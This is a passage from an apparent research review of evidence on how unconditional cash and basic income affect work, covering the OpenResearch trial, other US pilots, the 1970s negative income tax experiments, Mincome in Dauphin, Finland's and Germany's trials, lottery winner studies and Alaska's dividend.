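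Chance could explain some of the remaining gap between the survey and records estimates. The survey estimate is compatible with a fall of between zero and about 4.7 points, and the records estimate with a fall of between 2.7 and 10.5. The preferred figure of 4.1 falls within both ranges. It uses employer records where the researchers have them and survey answers for people who did not agree to the search. Because the records cover formal jobs better and nobody can drop out of them, the true effect seems more likely to be somewhat above the survey figure than below it.

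### A response that grew and then shrank

The gap in employment and earnings widened over the three years. People may drift away from work gradually as they lose skills and contacts, or they may need time to make changes such as enrolling on a course or moving when a lease ends. Education explains little of the widening. Under either explanation, one-year trials probably miss part of the response.

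The gap narrowed towards the end, and in some of the last quarters it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Recipients took more steps to find work in the final year, as one would expect with the payments about to end. After the payments stopped, the difference in the employer records was smaller and no longer statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about lasting harm, since most recipients seem to have been able to return to work. However, because recipients knew when the payments would end, the trial did not test how people behave when they expect the money to continue.

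Standard theory predicts that people respond much less to a three-year payment than to a permanent one, because they spread a windfall over their whole lives. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a 30-year-old who did this would spend only about 10% of the money during the three years, so the payment would barely change how rich she felt or how much she worked. Even on the highest estimate of their savings, however, participants used up about 85% of the money as it arrived, either by spending it or by earning less. Since they treated the $1,000 as ordinary monthly income, their response may be closer to the response to a permanent payment than the theory implies. It could still be smaller, because a person with three years of money has to think about her next job. It could also be larger if some people used the three years for a break they would have felt no hurry to take with a lifelong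 income.

### Who cut back most

The reduction in income was larger among participants who started above the poverty line than among those below it. This seems to contradict the simple model, in which a fixed payment should matter more to people who can earn less. But people below the poverty line may need the money for food and rent, as in the models with a subsistence level, and fewer of them would have had a job to leave. The reduction was also larger for people without a degree, people in their twenties and people without children. Vivalt and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory, and the groups overlap, since many people in their twenties have no children.

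Recipients in Texas also reduced their work much more than those in Illinois, according to both the surveys and the records. Vivalt and colleagues list several possible reasons. Living costs are lower in Texas, so $1,000 buys more there. Its public benefits are less generous, and the payments may have filled a bigger gap. Employment was also growing faster, so a person who quit could expect to find another job quickly. Two sites are too few to separate these explanations, but the last one is relevant to automation because people may keep jobs they fear they could not replace.

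### The other pilots

The OpenResearch trial is one of many. Corinth and Mayhew, economists at the free-market American Enterprise Institute, count 122 American pilots in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026). These pilots began between 2017 and 2025 and paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people. The Economic Security Project, a campaign group that funded some of the first pilots, counts more than 250 in *Right on Time* (2026). Only 52 of Corinth and Mayhew's 122 pilots have published results for individuals, and 30 of those chose recipients at random and reported employment.

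Across the 30 trials, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver. In the four trials with at least 500 recipients, which had 55% of all recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. The table shows these four and Baby's First Years, a smaller trial for new mothers that has made payments for the longest.

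| Trial | Monthly payment | Length | Recipients | Effect on employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (BIG:LEAP) | $1,000 | 12 months | 3,202 | −4 points |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $300 to $400 | 9 months | 1,067 | +0.2 points |
| OpenResearch | $1,000 | 36 months | 1,000 | −4.1 points |
| Compton, California | about $450 | 24 months | 695 | −5 points |
| Baby's First Years (four cities) | $333 | over 6 years | 400 | −1 point |

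The Chelsea trial ran during the worst part of the pandemic, and its researchers focused mainly on food and household finances. They found no significant effect on employment or hours. In Compton, where most recipients were Hispanic, income apart from the transfer fell moderately and so did spending. Baby's First Years pays low-income mothers $333 a month through a debit card labelled "4MyBaby", and its control group gets $20 a month. Researchers did not detect an effect on mothers' employment. The label may encourage mothers to think of the money as their child's, and the payment is too small to live on.

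Los Angeles had the most recipients by far, but 55% of the original sample dropped out. The randomised trials that reported dropouts lost 37% of their participants on average. Dropout matters most when the people who leave one group differ from those who leave the other. Suppose 100 people receive cash and 100 do not, and half of each group has a job. If ten people with jobs in the control group are too busy to answer the last survey and every recipient answers it, the control group's employment rate looks like 44%. The cash then appears to have raised employment by almost six points, even though it had no effect. Paying the control group a small sum, as OpenResearch did, gives its members a reason to stay in touch.

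Half of the 30 trials also had small samples, of 151 recipients or fewer. With groups of that size and about half of the people employed, chance alone can move the measured change in employment by about 11 points in either direction. If the true effect were a fall of four points, such a trial would have roughly a one-in-four chance of showing a rise. A simple average also gives a trial of 100 people the same weight as one of 3,202. Weighting Corinth and Mayhew's figures by the number of recipients changes the average from +0.8 to about −0.4.

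Sample size alone doesn't explain why the 26 smaller trials average a rise of about 1.4 points, because random error should push results down as often as up. Dropout may have skewed their results more, or they may have reached people for whom cash made working easier. Some also defined employment unusually, for example by counting unpaid care at home. The published trials may also not be typical of all 122, since organisers have less reason to publish disappointing results quickly.

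All of the trials ran at least partly during the pandemic or soon after it. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and then fell quickly. In the same period the federal government sent most households three rounds of payments, raised unemployment benefits and paid a larger child tax credit, so the control groups had extra cash as well. Corinth and Mayhew find no clear link between a trial's dates and its result. However, they cite a study by Lippold and Łuczywek of the 2021 child tax credit, which paid more for children under six than for older ones. The study compared parents on either side of that age cutoff and estimated an elasticity of −0.34, and −0.5 for parents on low incomes. People may therefore have been unusually ready to work less in those years.

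The four largest trials have an average elasticity of −0.18. Most earlier estimates lie between zero and about −0.1, according to the reviews that Corinth and Mayhew cite. The four trials therefore suggest a somewhat stronger response than economists used to assume.

### How supporters read the results

Supporters say this focus on averages misses what cash does for workers. In *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), the Economic Security Project reviews more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes with relevant findings. Employment among participants rose from 37% to 66% over the pilot in Seattle, and from 49% to 63% in Saint Paul.

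Neither of those two is among the 30 randomised trials, and a rise in employment over time proves little by itself. In OpenResearch's surveys, employment in the control group, which received $50 a month, rose by about 15 percentage points over a similar period. Economic Security Project reports that full-time employment among recipients in Ithaca, New York, rose by 10 percentage points in a year, while Corinth and Mayhew record no effect there on the share with any job. Both could be right if some recipients moved from part-time to full-time work, but there were only 110 recipients, so the rise could also be due to chance.

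Economic Security Project reports that single parents in the OpenResearch trial were 18% less likely to work two jobs and spent more and better time with their children. The payments clearly allowed some people to drop a second job to see their children, which is very different from giving up work. Across the whole sample, however, the reduction in work came mainly from main jobs, and time spent on childcare did not change. In Truthout's *Largest study on guaranteed basic income proves transformative for participants*, Elizabeth Rhodes, the trial's research director, objects to asking whether cash is good, comparing it to asking whether food is good.

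Vivalt and colleagues make a stronger defence in the paper itself. They argue that people who gave up some pay for free time showed how much they value that time, and that policymakers should count it as a benefit. Recipients kept most of the money as extra income, and the loss of tax revenue was modest. Whether to welcome the fall in work is a separate question from how large it was. The supporters' memo gives no good reason to prefer the small pilots to the large ones when estimating its size.

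### What short, local trials leave out

The trials were too small to change the labour market around them. If everyone in Dallas had received the money, employers might have had to pay more, as some did in Dauphin, and customers would have had more to spend. Corinth and Mayhew note that a permanent, universal payment is more likely than a short pilot to alter social norms about work, and that people might invest differently in education and training.

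Donors or governments funded the pilots, and recipients paid no income tax on OpenResearch's payments because they counted as gifts. The trials therefore do not measure the effects of the taxes that would fund a UBI, or the responses of better-paid people who would pay in more than they got back.

The OpenResearch trial left out several groups that matter for labour-force exit. Nobody was over 40 when it started, so it provides no evidence on whether workers in their late fifties would use a basic income to retire early. It also excluded people on federal disability benefits, for whom a basic income could replace a payment that depends on not working much.

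Wages for low-paid workers rose quickly during most of the trial, for both recipients and the control group. If automation were cutting pay, quitting would be riskier because a new job would be harder to find, but staying would also be worth less. A payment of $1,000 a month is about 0.4 of the pay for a 40-hour week at $15 an hour, and almost 0.8 at $7.50. The trials offer some hints about what happens as that ratio rises. Payments in the 30 trials ranged from 18% to 87% of household income, and Corinth and Mayhew found no sign that larger shares led more people to stop working. In the OpenResearch trial, the poorest participants reduced their work least. But both comparisons are between different people, and most of those on the lowest incomes had been poor before the trial began. Someone whose pay has just halved may have savings, a better-paid partner or a firm idea of what her work is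 worth, any of which could make her more willing to stop working.

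## Trials of an income floor in the 1970s, Finland and Germany

In the OpenResearch trial, people on low incomes received $1,000 a month whatever they earned, and about four fewer in every hundred had a job as a result. Earlier trials and those in Europe changed other things as well. In the 1970s the US and Canadian governments guaranteed families a minimum income, sometimes well above the poverty line, and reduced the payments as families earned more. In the Canadian town of Dauphin, every resident could claim. Finland let unemployed people keep their payment after they found a job, which raised the reward for work without giving them more money while they were unemployed. In Germany, a charity paid people living alone €1,200 a month, close to the country's poverty line for one adult.

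### The four US experiments

Between 1968 and 1980 the US government tested a negative income tax on about 8,700 low-income families in four experiments. Researchers randomly assigned each family to a control group or to one of several plans. Each plan had a guarantee, which was the payment to a family with no other income, and a withdrawal rate, which was the share of each dollar earned that was deducted from the payment. If the guarantee equalled the poverty line, payments ended when earnings reached twice that line under a 50% rate and about 1.4 times under a 70% rate.

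| Experiment | Years | Families | Guarantee (share of poverty line) | Withdrawal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania | 1968–72 | about 1,300 | 50% to 125% | 30%, 50% or 70% |
| Rural Iowa and North Carolina | 1970–72 | about 800 | 50% to 100% | 30%, 50% or 70% |
| Gary, Indiana | 1971–74 | about 1,800 | 75% or 100% | 40% or 60% |
| Seattle and Denver | 1970–80 | about 4,800 | about 95% to 140% | 50% or 70%, or a rate that began at 70% or 80% and fell as earnings rose |

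The poverty line for a family of four was then about 40% of median family income, so the guarantees ranged from roughly 20% to 55% of the median. By comparison, OpenResearch's payment of $12,000 a year was slightly below the poverty line for one person living alone.

The range of plans helped economists separate the two effects of a transfer. If two plans have the same withdrawal rate but different guarantees, workers on both keep the same share of each extra dollar, so a difference in hours between them reflects the income effect. Most recipients felt both effects, because they had more money and kept less of each extra dollar.

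In 1985 the economist Philip Robins averaged the results of the four experiments. Husbands worked 89 fewer hours a year (5%) than husbands in the control groups, or a little over two weeks of full-time work. Wives worked 117 fewer hours (21%) and single mothers 123 fewer (13%), about three weeks each. The percentage for wives is large mainly because they worked only about 550 hours a year to begin with. In 1986 the economist Gary Burtless averaged the results differently and found falls of 7% for husbands, 17% for wives and 7% for single mothers. *Basic Income in a Small Town* (Calnitsky and Latner, 2017) reports that men worked 0.5% to 9% fewer hours across the North American experiments.

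Few husbands stopped working altogether. In Seattle and Denver, much of the fall in work came from men taking longer to start a new job after losing or leaving one. Families promised five years of payments reduced their work more than those promised three, which suggests that a permanent payment would have a larger effect.

### Misreported earnings, dropout and later careers

A family whose payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar it earned could gain $50 by hiding $100 of earnings, while a control family had nothing to gain by doing so. Researchers later compared the earnings that families in Gary, Seattle and Denver gave in interviews with those that employers had reported to the government. They concluded that some recipients had under-reported their earnings more than the control group did, so the interviews overstated the fall in work for at least some groups.

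Families dropping out could bias the results in either direction, as in the recent pilots. Recipient families had less reason to keep answering questions once they earned too much to get a payment, and control families had little reason to stay at all. The Gary trial started with about 1,800 families and ended with fewer than 1,000.

Single mothers in the control groups could already claim welfare, which also shrank as they earned more, and New Jersey extended welfare to some two-parent families soon after its experiment began. The experiments therefore compared a negative income tax with the benefits of the time.

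Price and Song (2018), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, avoided many of these problems by matching the Seattle and Denver families to Social Security records and following them for four decades. Adults who had received the payments earned about $1,800 a year less than the control group after the experiment ended and were 6.3 percentage points more likely to apply for disability benefits. Price and Song suggest that recipients may have moved into different occupations. The payments had no significant effect on their children.

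*Essays on the economics of inequality*, a thesis that covers the same research, reports that most of the lost earnings fell between the ages of 50 and 60, which suggests earlier retirement. The payments had stopped long before then, so their direct income effect can hardly explain the gap. A few years of payments seem to have changed some people's working lives so that they stopped work sooner. In the OpenResearch study, the employment gap narrowed as the payments ended, but the results are too recent to show whether its participants will also retire earlier.

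### Mincome and the town of Dauphin

Canada ran its own experiment, Mincome, in Manitoba from 1975 to 1977. Some recipients were scattered across Winnipeg and rural Manitoba, among neighbours who could not claim. In Dauphin, a town of just under 9,000 people, all residents were eligible. The government had indexed the payments to inflation but not the research budget, so the money ran out before anyone analysed the results properly. The project closed in 1979 without an official report.

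A family of four with no earnings, in Dauphin or in the rural comparison sample, received the equivalent of 19,500 Canadian dollars a year in 2014 prices, about 38% of the median family income. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so a family that earned $6,000 had a total income of $22,500, and the payment ended at earnings of $39,000. About a fifth of the town took part at some point.

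In Winnipeg, men cut their hours by about 1%, married women by 3% and unmarried women by 4%, which is less than in most of the American experiments. Calnitsky and Latner found much larger effects elsewhere. They compared the share of households with any wages in a given month before and during the payments:

| Group | Households | Before | During | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural control group | 100 | 79.0% | 75.7% | −3.4 points |
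| Scattered rural recipients | 45 | 78.0% | 66.4% | −11.6 points |
| Dauphin recipients | 147 | 75.3% | 60.6% | −14.7 points |

The share of households with wages fell by 11.3 percentage points more in Dauphin than in the control group. Calnitsky and Latner call this a fall in labour market participation, but unlike the official measure, theirs still counts a household as participating after one of its two earners quits, and does not count a household whose only earner is looking for a job.

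Among the scattered recipients, who had the same guarantee and withdrawal rate, the share fell by 8.2 percentage points more than in the control group. Calnitsky and Latner attribute the remaining 3.1 points to living in a town where everyone had the same offer.

A community effect could make the total response larger than the sum of individual responses because people influence each other. If friends have already cut their hours, a person who does the same faces less disapproval and has company in her free time. One young married man in Dauphin said he had joined Mincome because "everybody else was". If the money alone led 8.2 people in every 100 to stop working, and each person who stopped led another 0.27 to follow, 2.2 more would stop, then 0.6, and so on, until about 11 had stopped.

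Other town-wide effects work in the opposite direction. Employers who lose workers may raise wages, as some in Dauphin did, and people who cut long hours may free up work for others who want more. Calnitsky and Latner estimate only the net effect.

The estimate of 3.1 points depends on only 45 scattered households and is not statistically significant at the usual level. The published margins of error are about the size one would get by treating each month of each household as a separate observation. A household with no wages in March probably had none in April either, so the true margins are wider.

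The main estimate of 11.3 points has its own problems. People over 50 headed 39% of households in Dauphin, against 13% in the control group, and older people are more likely to stop working over a few years anyway. The "before" figures come from a survey and the "during" figures from the office that calculated payments, and recipients had a reason to report less to that office. Recipients had also chosen to enrol, and people who expected to earn less had more to gain from enrolling.

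Census figures for the whole town offer a partial check. After adjusting for age, men's participation in Dauphin was about the same as in the rest of rural Manitoba in 1971, lower in 1976 and about the same again in 1981. For women, the gap in 1976 disappears after the adjustment. This pattern is consistent with a temporary effect on men. If participation had fallen by the full 11.3 points among the fifth of the town that enrolled, and had not changed among everyone else, it would have fallen by about two points across the town.

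The fall was 16.2 points among households headed by a single adult, 7.4 points among couples and 18.6 points among those under 30. Green (2021), in *Labour Supply Issues Related to a Basic Income and Income Assistance*, likewise identifies people without children as a group that would work less.

In a survey halfway through the experiment, about one in nine of the participants who explained why they had joined gave a reason that suggested less paid work. These reasons were being unable to find a job, illness or old age, studying, and caring for family. People may not admit to wanting a rest, but many of these reasons would also apply to workers whose jobs were disappearing.

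### Finland: keeping the payment after finding a job

Finland's trial began in January 2017 and lasted two years. Officials randomly chose 2,000 people from about 175,000 who were aged 25 to 58 and received the minimum unemployment benefit. Participation was compulsory. Participants received €560 a month, tax-free, in place of their benefit, which was worth about the same after tax.

The payment barely changed the income of people without a job. However, recipients who found work kept the whole payment, while people in the control group lost benefits as they earned. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) calculates that, for someone taking a job at €2,000 a month, the average share of pay lost to taxes and reduced benefits fell from 65.5% to 42.5%. This raised the monthly gain from working from €690 to about €1,150.

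In the first year, basic income recipients worked an average of 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The difference is not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from 2.3 fewer days to 5.4 more. This is a small response, given that the reward for taking a job rose by two-thirds. In the second year, recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group, which averaged 77 days.

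A change in the benefit rules makes the second figure hard to interpret. From January 2018, under the government's "activation model", unemployed people lost 4.65% of their benefit for three months unless they had worked at least 18 hours or spent five days in an employment programme over the previous three months. The rule applied fully to the control group, but to basic income recipients only if they also claimed unemployment benefit. About a third of recipients still did so at the end of the first year, mostly to get extra money for their children.

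If the new rule had pushed the control group into jobs, it would have hidden part of the effect of the basic income. Hämäläinen and Verho (2020), in *Activation model made evaluating the basic income experiment more complicated*, think this unlikely, because employment in the control group seems, if anything, to have weakened. Its members spent more time in programmes and took more occasional jobs that paid too little to count in the employment measure. Hämäläinen and Verho estimate the effect of the basic income at between one and a half and six days a year.

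Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues, in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, instead measured whether a person had a job at the end of the year. Recipients were 2.8 percentage points more likely to have one during the trial, but the difference disappeared after it ended. The gain was 3.6 points among men and not significant among women. The chapter also cites a 2025 study by Hämäläinen and two co-authors in which purchases of psychiatric drugs fell by 8% to 11%. The trial may therefore have improved recipients' mental health, even though it changed their work very little.

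Recipients no longer had to look for work or attend programmes, so they could have left the labour force and kept the full €560. Few seem to have wanted to avoid the programmes altogether, since recipients spent only 11% fewer days in them than the control group during the first year. Verho and colleagues think this is mainly because programme participants received extra money, including €9 a day for expenses.

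The results are of limited use for predicting whether workers would leave their jobs, because everyone in the trial began on unemployment benefit. The government had hoped to include employed people, but the tax authority could not change its systems in time. Many participants also had poor job prospects, as a third had only a basic education and 16% had a recorded health condition that made it harder to find work. Verho and colleagues suggest that some could not have got the better-paid jobs for which the incentive to work had improved most. Taxes also stayed the same, although a basic income for everyone would need higher ones.

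### Germany: €1,200 a month for three years

The German trial resembles OpenResearch's much more closely. A charity called Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") paid €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years from June 2021, and participants kept it whatever they earned. More than two million people applied. Participants had to be aged 21 to 40, live alone, have a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month and not have been unemployed for more than a year.

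Researchers sorted eligible applicants into groups of 32 who were alike on 28 characteristics, and drew about two recipients at random from each. The analysis covers 107 recipients and a control group of 1,580, although DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* page gives the total number paid as 122. The researchers also had employers' social security records for 99 recipients and 1,278 of the control group.

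Bernhard and colleagues found almost no effect on employment, which was 0.3 percentage points lower among recipients. Recipients' share of time in full-time jobs fell by about 5 points, and their share in part-time jobs rose by 3. In surveys, they reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the control group. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Recipients were also slightly more likely to be in education or training, but this could be chance too.

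The trial was too small to show that this result differs from the American one. The estimate is compatible with a fall in employment of about five percentage points, larger than the 4.1-point fall in OpenResearch's trial. The effects on earnings look more alike in the two countries. The cost of employing a recipient, including social insurance, fell by €145 a month. Without the employer's share of the insurance, that is a loss of about €120 in gross pay, or 10 cents for each euro of basic income, compared with 16 cents per dollar in the United States. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 25 cents per euro to a small gain.

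If the effect on employment really was smaller in Germany, one reason may be that about 94% of the participants already had paid jobs when the trial began, so most would have had to quit to stop working. In the American trial only 58% had a job at the start, and part of the employment gap came from recipients who were slower to take one. The German participants also lived alone, with no partner's wage to rely on.

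German employees at all but the smallest firms have a legal right to ask for shorter hours, and an employer needs a business reason to refuse. A worker who wants more free time can therefore go part-time, whereas an American with a fixed 40-hour job might have to keep those hours or quit. The shift from full-time to part-time work fits this explanation, but the evidence is weak because there were so few recipients.

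The participants' attitudes may also have mattered. The Germans had answered a public call for a basic income trial, while most of the Americans had replied to a letter offering "$50 or more". About half of the Germans supported the policy, and some may have kept working partly to prove that it works. However, the German payment was about 62% of participants' average net income, a larger share than in the OpenResearch trial, so one would expect the Germans to cut back their work more.

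Bernhard and colleagues also asked how large a pay cut people would accept before they quit, which matters if automation lowers wages. Recipients said 10.6% on average and the control group 10.8%. Recipients did not ask for higher pay before accepting a new job, either. The answers are hypothetical, and someone who quits over a pay cut may plan to change employers rather than stop working. Still, they give no sign that €1,200 a month made people less willing to accept lower pay.

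### Comparing the trials

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) summarises basic income experiments as showing limited adverse effects on labour supply. This fairly describes most of the average results, but the trials differed in what they offered, to whom and for how long.

| Trial | Floor or payment, relative to income | Length | Who was eligible | Effect on work |
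|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negative income tax | About 20% to 55% of median family income, withdrawn with earnings | Mostly 3 or 5 years | Low-income families | Hours: husbands −5%, wives −21%, single mothers −13% |
| Mincome, Winnipeg | Several floors, withdrawn with earnings | 3 years | Selected low-income households | Hours: men −1%, married women −3%, unmarried women −4% |
| Mincome, Dauphin | 38% of median family income, withdrawn with earnings | 3 years | Every resident | Enrolled households with any wages: −11.3 points |
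| Finland | About 18% of the median full-time wage, kept in work | 2 years | People on minimum unemployment benefit | +1.5 days a year, then +6.6 |
| Germany | About 62% of participants' net income, kept in work | 3 years | People aged 21 to 40 living alone on low or middle incomes | Employment −0.3 points, hours −1.3 a week |

None of the trials took place while automation was driving down the participants' wages. The Seattle and Denver trials came closest to testing an income floor that competes with a wage. Their guarantees ranged from $3,800 to $5,600 a year for a family of four, when a full-time job at the federal minimum wage paid about $3,300. Even so, Robins and Richard West estimated that husbands cut their hours by only about 7%, while wives cut theirs by about 25% and single mothers by about 15%. However, most of these husbands earned well above the minimum wage and knew they would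 need a job when the payments stopped.

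## Lottery prizes, dividends and pensions

Lottery prizes, dividends and pensions cover much of what short cash trials leave out. People in the trials knew that the payments would stop, whereas a lottery winner can make her prize last for life, and some prizes are large enough to replace a wage. Alaska pays a dividend to nearly everyone in the state every year. Some past pensions were generous compared with what their recipients could earn. However, recipients of these kinds of income did not have to fund them through higher taxes on their pay.

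### How a lottery works as an experiment

Among people who bought the same number of tickets for the same lottery draw, only chance decides who wins a large prize and who wins a small one. The number of tickets has to match because people who buy many differ from people who buy few. If the large winners later work less, the money must be the reason. Their wages and tax rates have not changed, so the difference measures the income effect alone.

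Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, came close to this ideal in Sweden. They sorted lottery players into "cells" within which the size of the prize was random. One lottery was a bank account that paid prizes instead of interest. One of its cells, for example, contains the 1,509 account holders who won exactly one fixed prize in December 1990. In a subscription lottery, they matched each large winner with up to 100 non-winners of the same age and sex who had the same number of tickets. A third group of winners drew their prizes on a morning television show. The sample covers about 201,000 people, who won about $650 million in total. Fewer than 9% won more than $1,400, but almost 1,500 prizes were worth $140,000 or more, and the estimates depend mainly on the large prizes.

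Researchers in the United States have not been able to compare people who held the same number of tickets in the same draw. *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 2001) used a survey of people who had played the Massachusetts lottery in the 1980s. Fewer than half replied, and winners of larger prizes were less likely to reply. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) avoided that problem by using federal tax records. It compared 90,731 people of working age who had won at least $30,000 with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings had moved together for seven years before the first group won, which supports the assumption that the timing of a win was random.

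### Winners in Massachusetts and Sweden

Massachusetts paid its major prizes in 20 yearly instalments, so winners received something like a very generous basic income. Imbens and colleagues used Social Security earnings records for six years before and after each win. They estimated that winners earned about 11 cents less for each dollar of prize money, excluding the 43 people who won more than $100,000 a year. Men and women responded alike. People aged 55 to 65 cut their earnings by about 29 cents per dollar, which suggests that some retired early.

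The 194 smaller winners received an average of $31,500 a year in 1986 dollars, more than twice their previous average earnings. The share with any earnings fell from about 75% in the year before the win to about 60% six years after it. It also fell by 12 points among players who had won only a small one-off prize, but these players were six years older on average, so more of them were reaching retirement. Among the 43 largest winners, who received an average of $160,000 a year, many times their old pay, the share fell from 70% to 33%.

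In Sweden, a prize of one million kronor (about $140,000) reduced the winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5% of the average. The fall was almost immediate and lasted more than ten years. The share of winners with significant earnings dropped by 2 percentage points. Cesarini and colleagues attribute between a third and 40% of the lost earnings to people who stopped working, and most of the rest to shorter hours. Average hours fell by 1.3 a week, and winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation. Their spouses also cut back, by about half as much.

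Some Swedish scratch-card winners received a lump sum, while others received 10,000 to 50,000 kronor a month for 10 to 50 years. The two groups reduced their earnings by similar amounts for prizes of the same total value. This result is useful for studying a UBI because it suggests that people treat a large sum and a long series of payments in much the same way.

Cesarini and colleagues then used a model of a whole working life to estimate how much winning a prize reduces people's lifetime earnings. For each dollar won, a winner aged 20 would give up 17 cents of after-tax earnings, and a winner aged 60 only 4 cents, because she has few working years left.

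### Why the American tax records show a larger response

Golosov and colleagues found a much larger response than either earlier study. American households earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income a year. They paid 11 cents less tax on their earnings, so their spending rose by about 58 cents.

Much of the gap comes from how researchers convert a prize into yearly income. Suppose a person wins a sum L at age k and wants to spend it evenly until she is T years old, while the rest earns interest at a rate r. She can spend this much each year:

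L × [r/(1 + r)] ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^−(T − k + 1)]

The table applies the formula to a $100,000 prize won at age 44, the winners' average age, and assumes death at 80. The American winners' households earned about $2,300 less a year for each $100,000 won, and the last column divides that drop in earnings by the yearly income.

| Interest rate | Yearly income from the prize | Earnings lost per dollar of yearly income |
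|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $3,490 | 66 cents |
| 2.5% | $4,070 | 57 cents |
| 10% | $9,370 | 25 cents |

The winner behaves the same way in all three rows. Assuming a higher interest rate converts the prize into a larger annual income, so the same fall in earnings implies a weaker response to that income. Imbens and colleagues assumed 10%, far more than savers earned on safe investments after inflation. Golosov and colleagues used 2.5%. To check the assumption that winners spread the money evenly, they also estimated each household's wealth from the investment income on its tax returns. By that estimate, winners used about $8,300 of their prizes a year, compared with $7,500 under the formula.

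Estimates also depend on how a study measures the prize and the response to it. The United States taxes lottery winnings as income, so the prize before tax overstates what a winner can spend. A study that leaves out the winner's spouse misses part of the response, and one that measures earnings after tax will find a smaller fall, particularly in a country with high taxes. The next table shows how the American estimate changes when Golosov and colleagues adopt the choices behind the earlier results, one at a time.

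| What the estimate measures | US tax records | Earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison with Sweden (prize after tax)** | | |
| Household earnings, 2.5% interest | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner's own earnings, 2.5% interest | 43 cents | 27 cents |
| Winner's own earnings, 1.5% interest | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner's own earnings after tax, 1.5% interest | 41 cents | 14 cents |
| **Comparison with Massachusetts (prize before tax)** | | |
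| Household earnings, 2.5% interest | 33 cents | not available |
| Winner's own earnings, 2.5% interest | 24 cents | not available |
| Winner's own earnings, 10% interest | 13 cents | 11 cents |

The two American studies give nearly the same estimate when compared on the same terms. The Swedish response is still more than a third smaller than the American one, even in the first row. Golosov and colleagues warn against using one country's estimate to predict another's, but they do not establish why the countries differ.

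The first row is the most relevant to a UBI, because both partners would receive the payment and the government would lose tax on any earnings they gave up. The 52 cents is an average, but the poorest quarter of American winners, ranked by income before the win, cut their household earnings by 31 cents per dollar and the richest quarter by 67 cents. The 31 cents is close to the 28 cents per dollar in the OpenResearch trial, counting the whole household.

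Richer winners lost more earnings per dollar won, partly because their time was better paid, but poorer winners were more likely to stop working. Per $100,000 won, the share of winners with a job fell by 5.2 percentage points in the poorest quarter and by 2.3 points in the richest. Quitting accounted for 58% of the lost household earnings among the poorest and 36% among the richest. As in the fixed-hours example, a given sum is more likely to lead someone to stop working if her job pays little.

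Like the Swedish winners, the Americans did not change employer more often, but they moved to different kinds of employers. An extra $10,000 a year made winners who stayed employed about 2 percentage points more likely to move to an employer with lower average wages, and about 2 points less likely to move to one with higher average wages. Golosov and colleagues think these winners were giving up pay for better working conditions. If so, a permanent income may improve some people's jobs, and the OpenResearch trial may have found no gain in job quality because it was too short.

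### Payments to a whole population

A lottery winner lives among people who won nothing, so her spending hardly affects the local job market. Alaska, by contrast, has paid a yearly dividend since 1982 to almost everyone who has lived there for at least a year, including children. The money comes from a diversified fund that the state built from oil royalties. The dividend was $331 in 1984, $2,072 in 2015 and $3,284 in 2022, when it included a supplement for energy costs. The average family receives about $3,900 a year.

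Nearly every Alaskan receives the state's Permanent Fund dividend, so researchers cannot compare recipients with other residents. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, instead compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the payments began. The share of Alaskans with a job was 0.1 percentage points higher than in the synthetic state, which is no detectable change. The share working part-time was 1.8 points higher, a rise of 17%. The data do not show whether the extra part-timers cut their hours or would otherwise not have worked.

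Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) studied the same dividend and found that it reduced hours worked. They used changes in the dividend from year to year and differences in family size, since a family of five receives five dividends. Their result and Jones and Marinescu's can both be right, because Alaskans spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff. That extra demand for workers helps large and small families alike, so a comparison between Alaskan families cancels it out and leaves the income effect. Jones and Marinescu's comparison with other states includes both effects.

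They estimated the size of each part from other research. The Swedish lottery results imply that the dividend should lower the share of Alaskans in work by about 1.7 points, and studies of local spending imply that it should raise the share by about 1.0 points. The expected net fall is 0.7 points, a little below what they measured. Their results by industry are consistent with this but only suggestive. Work seems to have fallen in industries that sell mainly outside the state, which gain little from local spending, and hardly changed in those that serve local customers.

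A tax-funded UBI is unlikely to produce the same offset, because Alaska's dividend brings in money from investments around the world, while a UBI would take from some residents much of what it gave to others. Total spending might still rise if the people who gained spent a larger share of their income than the people who paid, but by less than in Alaska. The dividend is also small. Even in 2022 it was about a tenth of a year's full-time pay at $15 an hour, so few people could have stopped working because of it.

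The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina pays its members a share of its casino profits, with no conditions and no end date. In the late 1990s, each adult received roughly $4,000 a year. Jones and Marinescu report that Akee and co-authors (2010) found the payments did not change how much parents worked. The casino also created jobs in the area, which could have hidden a small income effect.

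In late 2010 Iran cut its subsidies for energy and bread and began paying cash every month to more than 70 million people. The payment was worth about 28% of the median income per person. In *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply*, Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei (2018) used differences in when households started to receive the money to estimate its effect on work. They found no fall in hours or participation, and some increase among women and self-employed men. However, families had to pay more for fuel and bread, so they were much less than 28% better off. The government also fixed the payment in rials, and high inflation soon cut its value.

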